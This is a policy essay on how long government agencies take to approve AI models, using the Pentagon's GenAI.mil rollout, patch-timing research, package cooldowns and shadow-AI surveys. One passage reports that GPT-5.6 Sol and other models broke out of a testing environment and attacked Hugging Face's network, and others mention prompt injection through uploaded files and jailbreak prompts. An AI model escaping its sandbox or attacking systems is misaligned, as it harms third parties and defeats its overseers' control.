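| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The fall in effectiveness could easily be chance, because there were so few systems in one year. The nine-year record is stronger evidence. About half of the systems that received a verdict in that period were not fully effective, even though they had usually been through developmental testing. Ten of the 2025 evaluations had too little data for a full verdict.

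The common problems that DOT&E lists include immature software, poor reliability, weak network connections, cyber vulnerabilities and insufficient training. Most of these have little to do with how intelligent a system is, and an AI system could have any of them. In its report for 2002, DOT&E already called it a major failing that so many systems arrived at operational testing unready and then failed.

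These figures cover every kind of system on the list, and DOT&E's summary does not separate out those that use AI. To test AI systems, DOT&E wants more staff who understand software integration and data analysis, because without them the Pentagon cannot collect and analyse enough data to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". It also wants simulated test ranges for autonomous systems, and it wants its cyber teams to learn more about attacks that use machine learning. During the year, it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems survive attack.

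The *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) from SERC, a Pentagon-funded network of university researchers, similarly concludes that AI needs new ways of testing "both in scope and timing".

DOT&E also plans to rewrite its policy and manuals so that contractor, developmental and operational tests largely merge, and to draw on data from early users. Testers would then find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and a programme would spend less time between one kind of test and the next. The PAC-3 tests show the risk of merging, because contractor personnel hit nine of ten targets but soldiers later destroyed two of five. A merged programme would still need a stage in which ordinary users operate the system and people independent of the developer judge the results.

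There are fewer independent testers than there used to be. DOT&E planned to study which skills the Pentagon's test workforce had lost in recent cuts, and GAO has since found that the cuts limit how closely DOT&E can oversee programmes, as Breaking Defense reported in *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

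## How an AI system ages while it waits for approval

The vendor keeps releasing new versions of a system while testers examine one of them. The approval lag is the time between a model's public release and the day an institution's staff can use it. It includes testing time and waiting time, so a long lag does not show that testing was careful.

### The average age of the model in use

Suppose a vendor releases a new model every R days and an agency takes L days to approve each one. A model is L days old when staff first get it. They use it until the next one arrives R days later, when it is L + R days old. It ages evenly in between, so

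average age = L + R/2

With a new model every 60 days:

| Approval lag (days) | Average age of the model in use (days) | Newer models already public on its first day of use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 0 |
| 45 | 75 | 0 |
| 365 | 395 | 6 |

An agency with no lag would still use models that were 30 days old on average, because the vendor's newest model is that old on an average day. If the vendor released models twice as often, the average age of the models at an agency with a one-year lag would fall only from 395 days to 380, but its staff would be 12 models behind the public instead of six.

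The formula assumes that the agency starts reviewing each model on the day it comes out, which means running several reviews at once if the lag is long. An office that can only review one model at a time ends up using much older ones. When it finishes a review, it starts on the newest model, which is already a month old on average. If the review takes a year, the model is about 13 months old when staff start using it. They use it for another year while the next review runs, so it is about 25 months old when they replace it, and its average age in use is 19 months.

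### ChatGPT's 203 days

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for chatbots and similar tools, which troops and civilian staff can use for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join it (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In mid-June an OpenAI manager predicted a launch in "early July" (Defense One, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). The military version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks after the forecast date.

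The Department of War's launch release did not name a model version. In DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave it as "5.4 Terra". OpenAI seems to have introduced the name Terra later, with GPT-5.6, so the model was probably the ordinary GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). If so, the approval lag was 179 days. The 203 days since the announcement include 24 days before the public could use the model.

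By 31 August, GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in the 126 days after GPT-5.4, an average of one every 63 days, close to the 60 days in the table. If OpenAI kept that pace and the Pentagon kept its 179-day lag, Pentagon staff would use models that were about seven months old on average.

Work on the military version began in February, according to officials in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff may not put controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or contract details, into a commercial chatbot, so engineers had to build a separate environment. A former defence official who had done such work called it "arduous". The builders must find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. While the Defense Information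 Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

Building an environment is engineering, like the missile redesigns that delayed weapon programmes, so it is neither testing nor waiting. The NSA's attacks tested security. Nobody described a trial of whether ChatGPT fills in a travel form correctly, though the Pentagon may have run one. Without dates for each stage, we cannot tell how many of the 203 days anyone spent examining the system, or what happened in the eight weeks after early July.

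The next version should be quicker because the environment now exists. At launch, DefenseScoop's source promised that GPT-5.6 Terra would come "soon", but that model had already missed the 30-day limit in the Pentagon's January strategy.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, took longer. The Pentagon said on 22 December 2025 that it would add Grok (Munene, *Pentagon Adds xAI's Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*), and officials promised it for early 2026. It arrived 252 days after the announcement, on the same day as ChatGPT.

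### Claude and the contract dispute

Claude, made by Anthropic, is missing from GenAI.mil because of a contract dispute that testers could not have resolved. In December 2025 officials expected it to join the platform. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models it bought for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. On 3 March the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

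The courts have disagreed about the two legal designations the department relied on. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had enough grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. As of 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

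Claude's approval lag on GenAI.mil has no end date, and a faster review would not shorten it. An average of approval lags across vendors should exclude cases like this if it is meant to show how thorough or slow the reviewers are.

### Other routes into government

| Model | Where staff could use it | Public release | Available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT Gov, an early version for agencies | May 2024 | January 2025 | about 8 months |
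| GPT-5.4 | Amazon's government cloud | 5 March 2026 | early June 2026 | about 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 | GenAI.mil | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 days |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Enterprise, for federal customers | 9 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 | Department of Health and Human Services | 9 July 2026 | late July 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks |

These are all OpenAI models, and a vendor is more likely to publicise a quick arrival than a slow one. Still, even one company's models took from one day to eight months to arrive.

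An OpenAI spokesperson gave the one-day figure in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). That was possible because FedRAMP approves a service rather than a model. FedRAMP authorised ChatGPT Enterprise on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), and in July OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to the already approved service. The security evidence was therefore older than the model's release. That is reasonable for questions such as where the vendor stores conversations and who can log in, because a new model changes little about them, though it may change ChatGPT's answers a lot.

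The approval lag also excludes any scrutiny before release. OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 13 days before the public release, and the preview included work with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to delay the release, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after the discussions. So an agency with a one-day lag received a model that officials had already had some chance to influence.

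Different security needs justify some of the gap between one day and 179. The Pentagon accredited ChatGPT Mil at Impact Level 5, its highest level for unclassified data, and built it for more than three million people whom foreign intelligence services have good reason to target. A civilian agency with a few thousand users can accept a more ordinary set-up.

### Support and repairs

If an agency keeps the same version of a model and the same settings, the model will answer a given question about as well in August as it did in March. Meanwhile, the vendor's support for it, what attackers know about it and the world it is used in all change.

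Vendors withdraw old models quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it told ChatGPT users that they could keep the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, for three more months, until 5 June, according to Parameter's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4* (2026). An agency that had started to approve GPT-5.2 for use through that service would have had to finish before then or start again. An agency with its own copy in a separate environment can probably keep an old model running for longer, depending on the contract and whether the vendor still fixes problems in it. Staff who depend on a vendor's service may find that the model they were trained to use has been replaced by one that nobody in the agency has examined.

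Unrepaired weaknesses are a more familiar danger. Attackers collect and share the faults of ordinary software, so an unpatched program becomes easier to attack even though its code has not changed. Language models have much the same problem, because a prompt that gets past one version's safeguards keeps working for as long as people use that version. Attackers could practise on the public version of GPT-5.4 for 179 days before the first soldier logged in to ChatGPT Mil. Other people may also have found and reported faults in that time.

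Outsiders cannot type into ChatGPT Mil, but they can try prompt injection through documents that staff upload. The military version has extra security functions and an offline search feature, which presumably uses stored pages, so a hostile website has less chance of reaching the model. These protections are outside the model, so engineers can improve them without replacing it. The time needed to approve a repair therefore matters. If a repair had to go through the same process as a new model, with a lag of 179 days, a security hole found on launch day would stay open for about six months.

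### A world that has changed since training

Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the conditions a model is used in move away from those in its training data. Suppose the maintenance software in the hypothetical army purchase catches 90% of breakdowns in the vehicles it was trained on, and the army fits a new engine to a third of the fleet while the purchase drags on. If the software catches only 60% of breakdowns in the vehicles with the new engine, its overall rate falls to 80%, even though the software hasn't changed.

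The test report also goes out of date. If the army tested the software in January and fielded it in December, the 90% figure describes January's fleet. Six weeks of testing are therefore more useful at the end of a year's wait than at the start, unless somebody repeats part of the test on recent records before fielding. A late test is also more useful if the agency can still choose which version to field.

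For a chatbot, drift mostly means not knowing about recent events. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model's training data end on 31 August 2025, which is exactly one year before ChatGPT Mil went live. Five days after that cutoff, President Trump signed the order that renamed the Pentagon the Department of War. The White House's "Unbiased AI Principles" for language model contracts came in December. A contracting officer who asked GPT-5.4 which clauses such a contract needs, without using search, could get a well-written answer that omits those principles.

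Of those 365 days, 186 had passed before OpenAI released the model, and procurement reform cannot remove them. The age of the model's knowledge is then about 186 + L + R/2. With a new model every 60 days (R), cutting the lag (L) from 45 days to 5 would reduce the average age of the model from 75 days to 35, but the average age of its knowledge only from 261 days to 221. A search tool with current documents helps far more with this problem than faster approval does.

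Vendors can also cause drift by changing a model while keeping its name, which can leave an agency running a system that behaves differently from the one its paperwork describes. Agencies avoid this by fixing the exact version in the contract, but then they have to approve the next version.

### Comparing one generation with the next

Errors are the easiest place to look for harm from using an older model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer false statements than GPT-5.2. Suppose an office uses a model to draft 10,000 letters, and the older model gets 6% of them wrong and the newer one 4%. If staff catch three-quarters of the errors, 150 wrong letters go out with the older model and 100 with the newer. If the letters are about people's benefits, the 50 extra mistakes make the older model less safe.

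The newer model also read documents better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the average error on a test of turning scanned pages into text fell from 0.140 to 0.109. This means that roughly 11 characters in 100 would need correcting, down from 14.

The next releases were less consistent. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. ndurner's newsletter post *GPT 5.6 release* reports that Sol invents facts less often than GPT-5.5, but that Terra and Luna invent them more often. The post gives no figures, so the difference may be small. The Pentagon is due to receive Terra next. Faster approval would give its staff a newer model, but possibly not a better one on this measure than GPT-5.5, which they never got.

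Vendors do not aim for the highest accuracy in every release. OpenAI presented Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. An agency that assumes a higher version number means fewer errors may buy a cheaper model without realising it.

An agency can run both models on its own questions, but a small test can't reliably detect a small difference. If the models' error rates were 6% and 4%, a test of 300 questions would produce about 18 errors from one and 12 from the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the agency would need roughly 1,900 questions for each model. Checking all 3,800 answers at ten minutes each would take one specialist about 16 weeks. Only large agencies, or several small ones working together, can do that for every release.

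Resistance to attack is harder to compare, because the newer model is usually capable of more. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the model's safeguards as its strongest yet and said it had spent several weeks attacking and hardening them. That is the vendor's own judgement of the protections, not a measure of how often attackers now succeed. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of several OpenAI models that broke out of a testing environment and carried out an automated attack on the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An older model, even with weaker safeguards, might not have been able to do that.

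The attack began in a developer's test set-up, not in a government office, so it is weak evidence about the risk of using Sol to summarise reports. It does matter for agencies that want models to act for them, for instance by running code on their networks. A year-old model could be easier to trick in that role but do less damage once tricked. To decide which model is safer, an agency would have to give the same attackers the same time and system access with each model, then compare what they managed to do.

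### Losing usefulness without losing safety

Much of what staff lose by waiting is convenience. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a test of operating a desktop computer, slightly above the human score of 72.4%. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon said other features would follow. A logistics clerk loses an hour copying figures between two programs by hand because the approved chatbot can't do it. That puts nobody in more danger, and a chatbot that can't click on anything has fewer ways to cause harm.

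The harm from a delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. During the 203 days, Pentagon staff could use Gemini on the same platform. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for work with text, and that people should be able to choose. The delay therefore mostly meant using one good chatbot instead of another, a much smaller loss than having none.

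Some errors by an older model can either waste time or harm someone. If the model misreads a scanned form and the clerk notices, the office loses a few minutes, but if the clerk doesn't notice, someone may lose a payment.

How much an AI system's age matters depends most on its job. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and most of the work there is planning, policy and administration, where an out-of-date model usually produces an out-of-date draft that somebody can correct. But a system that identifies aircraft from radar or video may, on its first day in service, fail to recognise a new type of drone that the other side started flying during the year the system waited for approval. The crew may have less than a minute to notice the error.

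## Whether waiting lets others find the faults first

The best argument for delay without testing is that other people use the system while an agency works through its approvals. They complain about the faults they find, and the vendor fixes some of them. An agency that starts six months late may therefore get a better version than the first customers did, even if nobody in the agency has examined it.

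Researchers have measured how quickly people find faults in ordinary software. Most of the evidence is about security, because administrators constantly have to choose between installing an update now and letting others install it first.

### When to install a patch

A patch is a small update that repairs a fault. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of how administrators share advice online, gives examples of harm from delaying a patch and from installing one. The WannaCry attackers used a security hole for which a patch had been available for months. In 2018, a Microsoft patch deleted files from people's home directories.

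In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) looked for the best time to install a security patch. They took 136 entries from a public catalogue of security flaws, dated 1999 to 2001, and checked whether the vendor had later revised or withdrawn its patch. Vendors had done so for 20 of the 112 patches that could be judged, about 18%. Half of those 20 problems came to light within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. In 16 of the 20 cases the vendor released a better patch on the day it announced the problem, so an administrator who had waited would have gone straight to the corrected version. Three of the corrected patches were faulty too.

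The researchers recommended waiting 10 or 30 days to install a patch, because the curve of patch problems resolved over time bends at about those ages. With only 20 bad patches in the data, the bends could easily be chance. The researchers based their advice almost entirely on how patches fail, because they had no good figures for the risk of waiting. Many victims never reported break-ins, and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable.

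### How long a wait is worth it

A simple formula puts both risks together. An agency is using an old version of a system, and a new version has just come out. Let C be the expected cost of the new version's faults if the agency installs it today, and D the cost of a successful attack on the old one. Other users find faults in the new version, and the vendor fixes them, at a rate p per day. Attacks on the old version arrive at a rate q per day. If the agency waits t days, its expected cost is

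C e^(−pt) + D(1 − e^(−qt))

The first term falls as the agency waits. It has the same shape as the count of undiscovered faults in Goel and Okumoto's reliability growth model, except that strangers do the finding. The second term rises, because an attack on the old version becomes more likely with each day. Waiting slightly longer saves Cp e^(−pt) per day and costs Dq e^(−qt) per day. The best moment is when the two are equal, which gives

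t = ln(Cp/Dq) / (p − q)

This is the cheapest moment only if p is greater than q. If Dq is greater than Cp, the answer is negative, so the agency should install the new version at once.

Suppose that others find a tenth of the remaining faults each day (p = 0.1), the daily chance of an attack is about 1% (q = 0.01), and C and D are equal (both are 100 in the table). The best wait is then about 26 days. If an attack would do ten times as much harm as the faults, the best wait is zero. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the total behaves.

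| Wait (days) | Cost of faults in the new version | Cost of attacks on the old version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| 14 | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| 26 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 179 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| 365 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

An agency that misses the best day to install a new version by a couple of weeks loses little. But after a wait of 179 days, the probable approval lag of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's portal, most of the benefit of waiting is gone, and after a year the agency is about as badly off as if it had installed the version on the first day.

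Beattie and colleagues used a slightly different rule, which is to install a patch on the first day when the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of not patching. With the numbers above, that is day 18, with a total of 33 instead of 30.

Their data suggest that p is lower than 0.1. If half of the bad patches come to light in 17.5 days, p is about 0.04. Only 18% of patches were bad, so C is 18% of the cost of recovering from a bad one. If a break-in costs as much to clean up as a bad patch, waiting is worthwhile only when the daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched hole is below about 0.7%. That chance may well be higher for a machine that attackers can reach from the internet.

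The attack rate is the hardest number to find. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compares the dates of patches and of known attacks for 590 flaws. After excluding 135 that a catalogue had listed in bulk, it finds that the patch came first for 307 flaws, by a median of 188 days, and evidence of attack came first for 59, by a median of about a week. But most of the attack dates are the days a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks may have begun much earlier. The rate is also probably rising. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let them turn that information into a working attack very quickly. If q rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the best wait in the example would fall from 26 days to 14.

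### Security flaws that take years to find

Strangers find security flaws far more slowly than a tenth of the remaining faults a day, a rate that would leave a system nearly clean after two months. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected the 140 flaws that people reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions, and traced each to the version that introduced it.

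Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first. Half of those 87 flaws took more than two and a half years to find. People found only 16 of them in the first year, so an institution that adopted the first version a year late would have received 16 repairs and inherited the other 71 flaws.

The software did get safer. Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the researchers estimated that people had found about two-thirds of them by the end. They could not measure how hard people were looking, and a drop in effort would also reduce reports. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*,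 Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox. They found that both became more secure with time, although newer code was not necessarily better.

Ozment and Schechter also found that a curve of the form e^(−pt) did not fit their data. The waiting formula therefore likely underestimates how many security flaws remain, because the remaining ones get harder to find.

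A product may even be safest from attackers when it is new. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and several web servers. The median time from a release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw was 110 days. In 62% of the releases, this period, which they called the honeymoon, was longer than the gap between the first flaw and the second. If people found the easy flaws first, one would expect the opposite. The researchers attribute the honeymoon to the time attackers need to learn a system. As evidence, they report that 77% of the first flaws were inherited from earlier versions, and that the honeymoon effect was weaker for these than for new flaws.

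An attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to announce it, so a quiet period in public reports does not prove that a product is safe. New releases also tend to have few users at first, which may give researchers less reason to look for flaws. Still, if the pattern holds, an institution that takes six months to approve a product starts using it only after the quiet period has ended.

These results fit with Beattie's. Ordinary faults, such as a patch that deletes files, show up when many people use the software, so a few weeks of other people's use can reveal many of them. A security flaw can go unnoticed through years of normal use until somebody looks for it. Waiting a month is therefore a reasonable protection against ordinary faults but does very little about security flaws.

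### Cooldowns

Programmers build software largely out of packages, which are components they download from public registries. An attacker who steals a package author's password can publish a poisoned version, and automatic update tools may install it in thousands of projects within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker did this in September 2025 to chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The registry removed the poisoned versions after roughly two hours.

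A cooldown is a rule that stops a tool from installing a new software version until that version has been public for a set time. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of them. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of their 41 malicious releases.

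Both counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. A patient attacker could also write code that does nothing until the usual cooldown has passed. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that waiting without testing can make software safer, and the waits are very short. GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that its update tool, Dependabot, would wait three days by default, except for security fixes, which go out immediately. According to Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026), several tools also lift the wait when somebody publishes a warning about the version a user is stuck on. In these cases, Dq in the formula is too large for any wait to be worthwhile.

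Short waits work here because the fault is deliberate. Poisoned code has to do something harmful, and security companies scan new packages for signs of it. But Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, points out that accidental weaknesses would get through any cooldown.

### When everyone waits

A cooldown also depends on other people installing new releases sooner. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who install at once become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone who waits. Beattie and colleagues noted the same problem in a 2002 footnote, saying that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

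The formula shows why. The rate p depends on how many people use the new version. If enough people hold back that p falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the best wait in the example grows from 26 days to 69, and the total cost at that wait rises from 30 to 75. Each user then has a reason to wait longer, which lowers p further. Once p is no higher than q, waiting gains nothing.

Free-riding was not yet a serious problem in the spring of 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned on Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April, most often with a seven-day wait. GitHub's new default has presumably raised that number a great deal.

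How much this matters depends on who finds the malicious code. If victims find it, making everyone wait three days only means that everyone gets hacked three days later. If automatic scanners find it, everyone can wait and still benefit. Paterson wants the registries to hold every new release in a queue for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it, much as the Debian operating system keeps new packages out of its "testing" version for two to ten days. Part of the delay would then be used for testing.

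### Waiting for others to try an AI model

A popular chatbot has far more users than any one agency has staff, so people probably find its ordinary failures quickly. Within weeks of a release, they will have noticed that it miscounts table rows or invents legal citations. An agency that reads their complaints can keep its staff from using the chatbot for those tasks.

Attackers can also practise on the public copy of an AI model while the agency waits. The formula counts only attacks on the old version, so it makes waiting look better than it is. The longer the agency waits, the more people know about both the model's faults and its weaknesses to attack.

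The late adopter benefits fully only if the fixes reach its copy. An administrator who waits for a corrected patch installs that patch, but an agency that chose a model version in March and got it approved in August will field the March version unless somebody updates it in the meantime. AI vendors also often correct a model's mistakes by releasing a new model, which may need its own approval. If the fixes never reach the agency's copy, the first term of the formula stays at C however long the agency waits, and the best wait is zero. An agency that buys access to a service that the vendor keeps up to date does get the fixes, along with any new faults.

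Other people also cannot find faults that appear only with the agency's own files and rules. If strangers can find only a share s of the faults, the best wait becomes

t = ln(sCp/Dq) / (p − q)

If strangers can find only half of the faults and the other numbers stay the same, the best wait falls from 26 days to 18, and the lowest total cost rises from 30 to 75. If they can find only a tenth, there is no point in waiting for them. The agency has to find the faults that strangers can't, either by testing the system or by using it.

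Waiting helps least with specialised systems. The company that sells the army its breakdown-prediction software may also have trucking firms as customers, and they will find some of the faults. Software that recognises enemy drones has no public users, so p is close to zero until some unit starts using it, and storing it for a year reveals no faults. Each unit would prefer another to go first, as each programmer would. The first unit suffers the effects of the mistakes, and the others benefit only if they hear about them, which they may not, since testers in one US service need not read another's evidence.

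## When staff use unapproved AI instead

An agency that waits for others to find a product's faults is relying on its staff to wait too. Most of them have a chatbot on their phone or could install one in a minute. If they use it for work, untested AI is in the office despite the delay, and the agency knows nothing about it.

### From a task to a personal account

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has to summarise a 40-page medical file before a hearing the next morning. The office has no approved AI tool, or has one that can't read scanned pages. At home, she pays for a chatbot that reads them well. She uploads the file, gets a summary in a minute, corrects one date and pastes the text into the case record without her colleagues knowing.

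The claimant's medical history is now on a company's servers, under consumer terms that the caseworker accepted for herself. Depending on her settings, the company may keep the conversation and train future models on it. The White House rule against training on an agency's non-public data does not help, because it works through contracts and the agency has no contract covering this use. If the claimant appeals, the agency cannot show where the summary came from, since the only record is in a private account. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) points out that this also makes freedom-of-information and record-keeping laws hard to apply. Nobody has checked whether this chatbot summarises medical files reliably. If it leaves out a diagnosis and the caseworker doesn't notice, the claimant may lose the case.

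An agency that gives an approved chatbot only a security review has not checked the accuracy of its summaries either, and the caseworker's own subscription may give her a newer and better model. Unapproved AI is clearly worse for data protection and record-keeping, but it could be more or less accurate than the approved tool.

### How a subscription escapes the purchasing rules

Many chatbot subscriptions cost $20 or $30 a month. *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, an article from the technology research firm Forrester, describes how they fall below the limits in US state purchasing rules. California, New York and Pennsylvania let officials make IT purchases below $5,000 with little central attention. A manager could buy a year's subscriptions for 13 people at $30 a month, or for 20 people at $20 a month, and stay under that limit.

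Limits like this make sense for keyboards and printer cartridges, where a cheap purchase can't do much harm. With a chatbot, price is a poor guide to risk, because staff can paste as many personnel files into a $20 subscription as into a $1 million system. A small purchase may still need a security authorisation, but the security office probably learns about much new software through purchase requests, and free accounts or accounts that staff pay for themselves don't produce any.

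Staff may use unapproved AI without choosing to. Forrester notes that vendors build AI into ordinary products such as grammar checkers and report editors, and that staff may not realise a feature sends their text to another company. The agency may have approved the product years before the vendor added the feature.

### How common it is

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, sponsored by Google, draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. It rates workplaces on "enablement", roughly how well they provide approved tools and technical support. Among AI enthusiasts in low-enablement workplaces, 64% reported using personal logins and 70% reported using AI for work tasks without their manager's knowledge.

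Those percentages describe only keen users in badly equipped workplaces, not public servants in general. Public First gives no matching figures for enthusiasts in well-equipped workplaces, who may use personal accounts just as much, so it is unclear how much of the secret use comes from a lack of tools. Even with those figures, the comparison would be partly circular, because a workplace's enablement score falls when staff use personal accounts instead of workplace tools.

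The sample is weak too. According to Public First's *Methodology*, it had about 300 people per country, drawn from online panels whose members volunteer for surveys in return for a small payment. Enthusiasts in low-enablement workplaces must be a small part of the total. If there were 100 of them, the 64% would have a margin of error of about nine points, even if the panels were representative. Google also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells approved AI tools to governments and the index recommends purchasing rules that encourage agencies to buy AI through the cloud.

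Even so, the survey offers good evidence that a lack of tools does not always lead to shadow AI. In low-enablement organisations, 33% of the people who use AI in their private lives never use it at work. Germany is the clearest case. In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption* factsheet for Germany, 44% of public servants say their organisation doesn't provide the resources they need to use AI effectively, and 32% are unsure what policies it has. But most say they have never used AI at work through a personal account or without their manager's knowledge, and over a third have never used it at work at all. Public First attributes this to a culture of following rules, in which people avoid doing things they aren't sure are allowed. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit unapproved use, even in an anonymous survey.

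A Thomson Reuters survey gives a more useful figure for public servants as a whole: 27% of the government professionals who responded said they use AI tools their organisation has not approved. Butler, who works for the company's research institute, puts the figure across all professions at 34%. Thomson Reuters sells software to governments, so it is not a disinterested source either, and the question did not separate someone who once asked a chatbot for a synonym from someone who uploads case files every day.

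The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University with no AI product to sell, surveyed more than 1,000 civil servants in 12 US states. It found that one in four used generative AI for work and one in six used it at least weekly. It did not ask whether their employers had approved the tools, but 51% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and another 9% said it had none. This also casts doubt on the 27%, because people who don't know the rules can't reliably report whether they are breaking them. The true figure could be higher or lower.

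Use also varied widely by job. In the Hoover survey, 71% of higher education staff used generative AI, against 13% or fewer of those in the courts, social work, prisons and the police. The jobs with the most sensitive files had some of the lowest use. However, the survey predates current tools by a few years, and use has grown quickly since.

### Why staff do it

Few surveys ask staff about their reasons. BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaks, came closest with a survey of 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff. According to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 49% used AI tools that their employer had not approved. Of those surveyed, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option, and 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security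 risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines.

The 63% figure supports the idea that staff use unapproved AI because they lack approved tools, but the 60% figure suggests that supplying a tool won't end the practice if it is slower or worse than the unapproved ones. Both figures measure what people find acceptable, not why they used unapproved AI. Findings from private companies also may not apply to a ministry, where a leak can bring a criminal investigation.

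Senior people were the most likely to put speed ahead of privacy or security: 69% of presidents and top executives did, compared with 37% of administrative staff. If that holds in government, the officials who sign the rules on AI are among the most likely to ignore them. About a third of employees had shared research or data sets through unapproved tools, more than a quarter had shared employee data such as names and pay, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data.

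### Note-taking tools in English surgeries

Doctors in England began using unapproved AI while the health service was still working out how to approve it. The tools, known as ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical notes. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service, wrote to doctors to promote the tools and set minimum standards for them. On 9 June its chief clinical information officer wrote again to warn that some non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (Newsio 2025, republishing a Sky News investigation).

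The letter told NHS organisations to stop dealing with suppliers that did not comply. According to Patient Safety Learning (2025), it also said that liability for mistakes would fall on the local hospital trust, the doctors' practice or the individual clinician.

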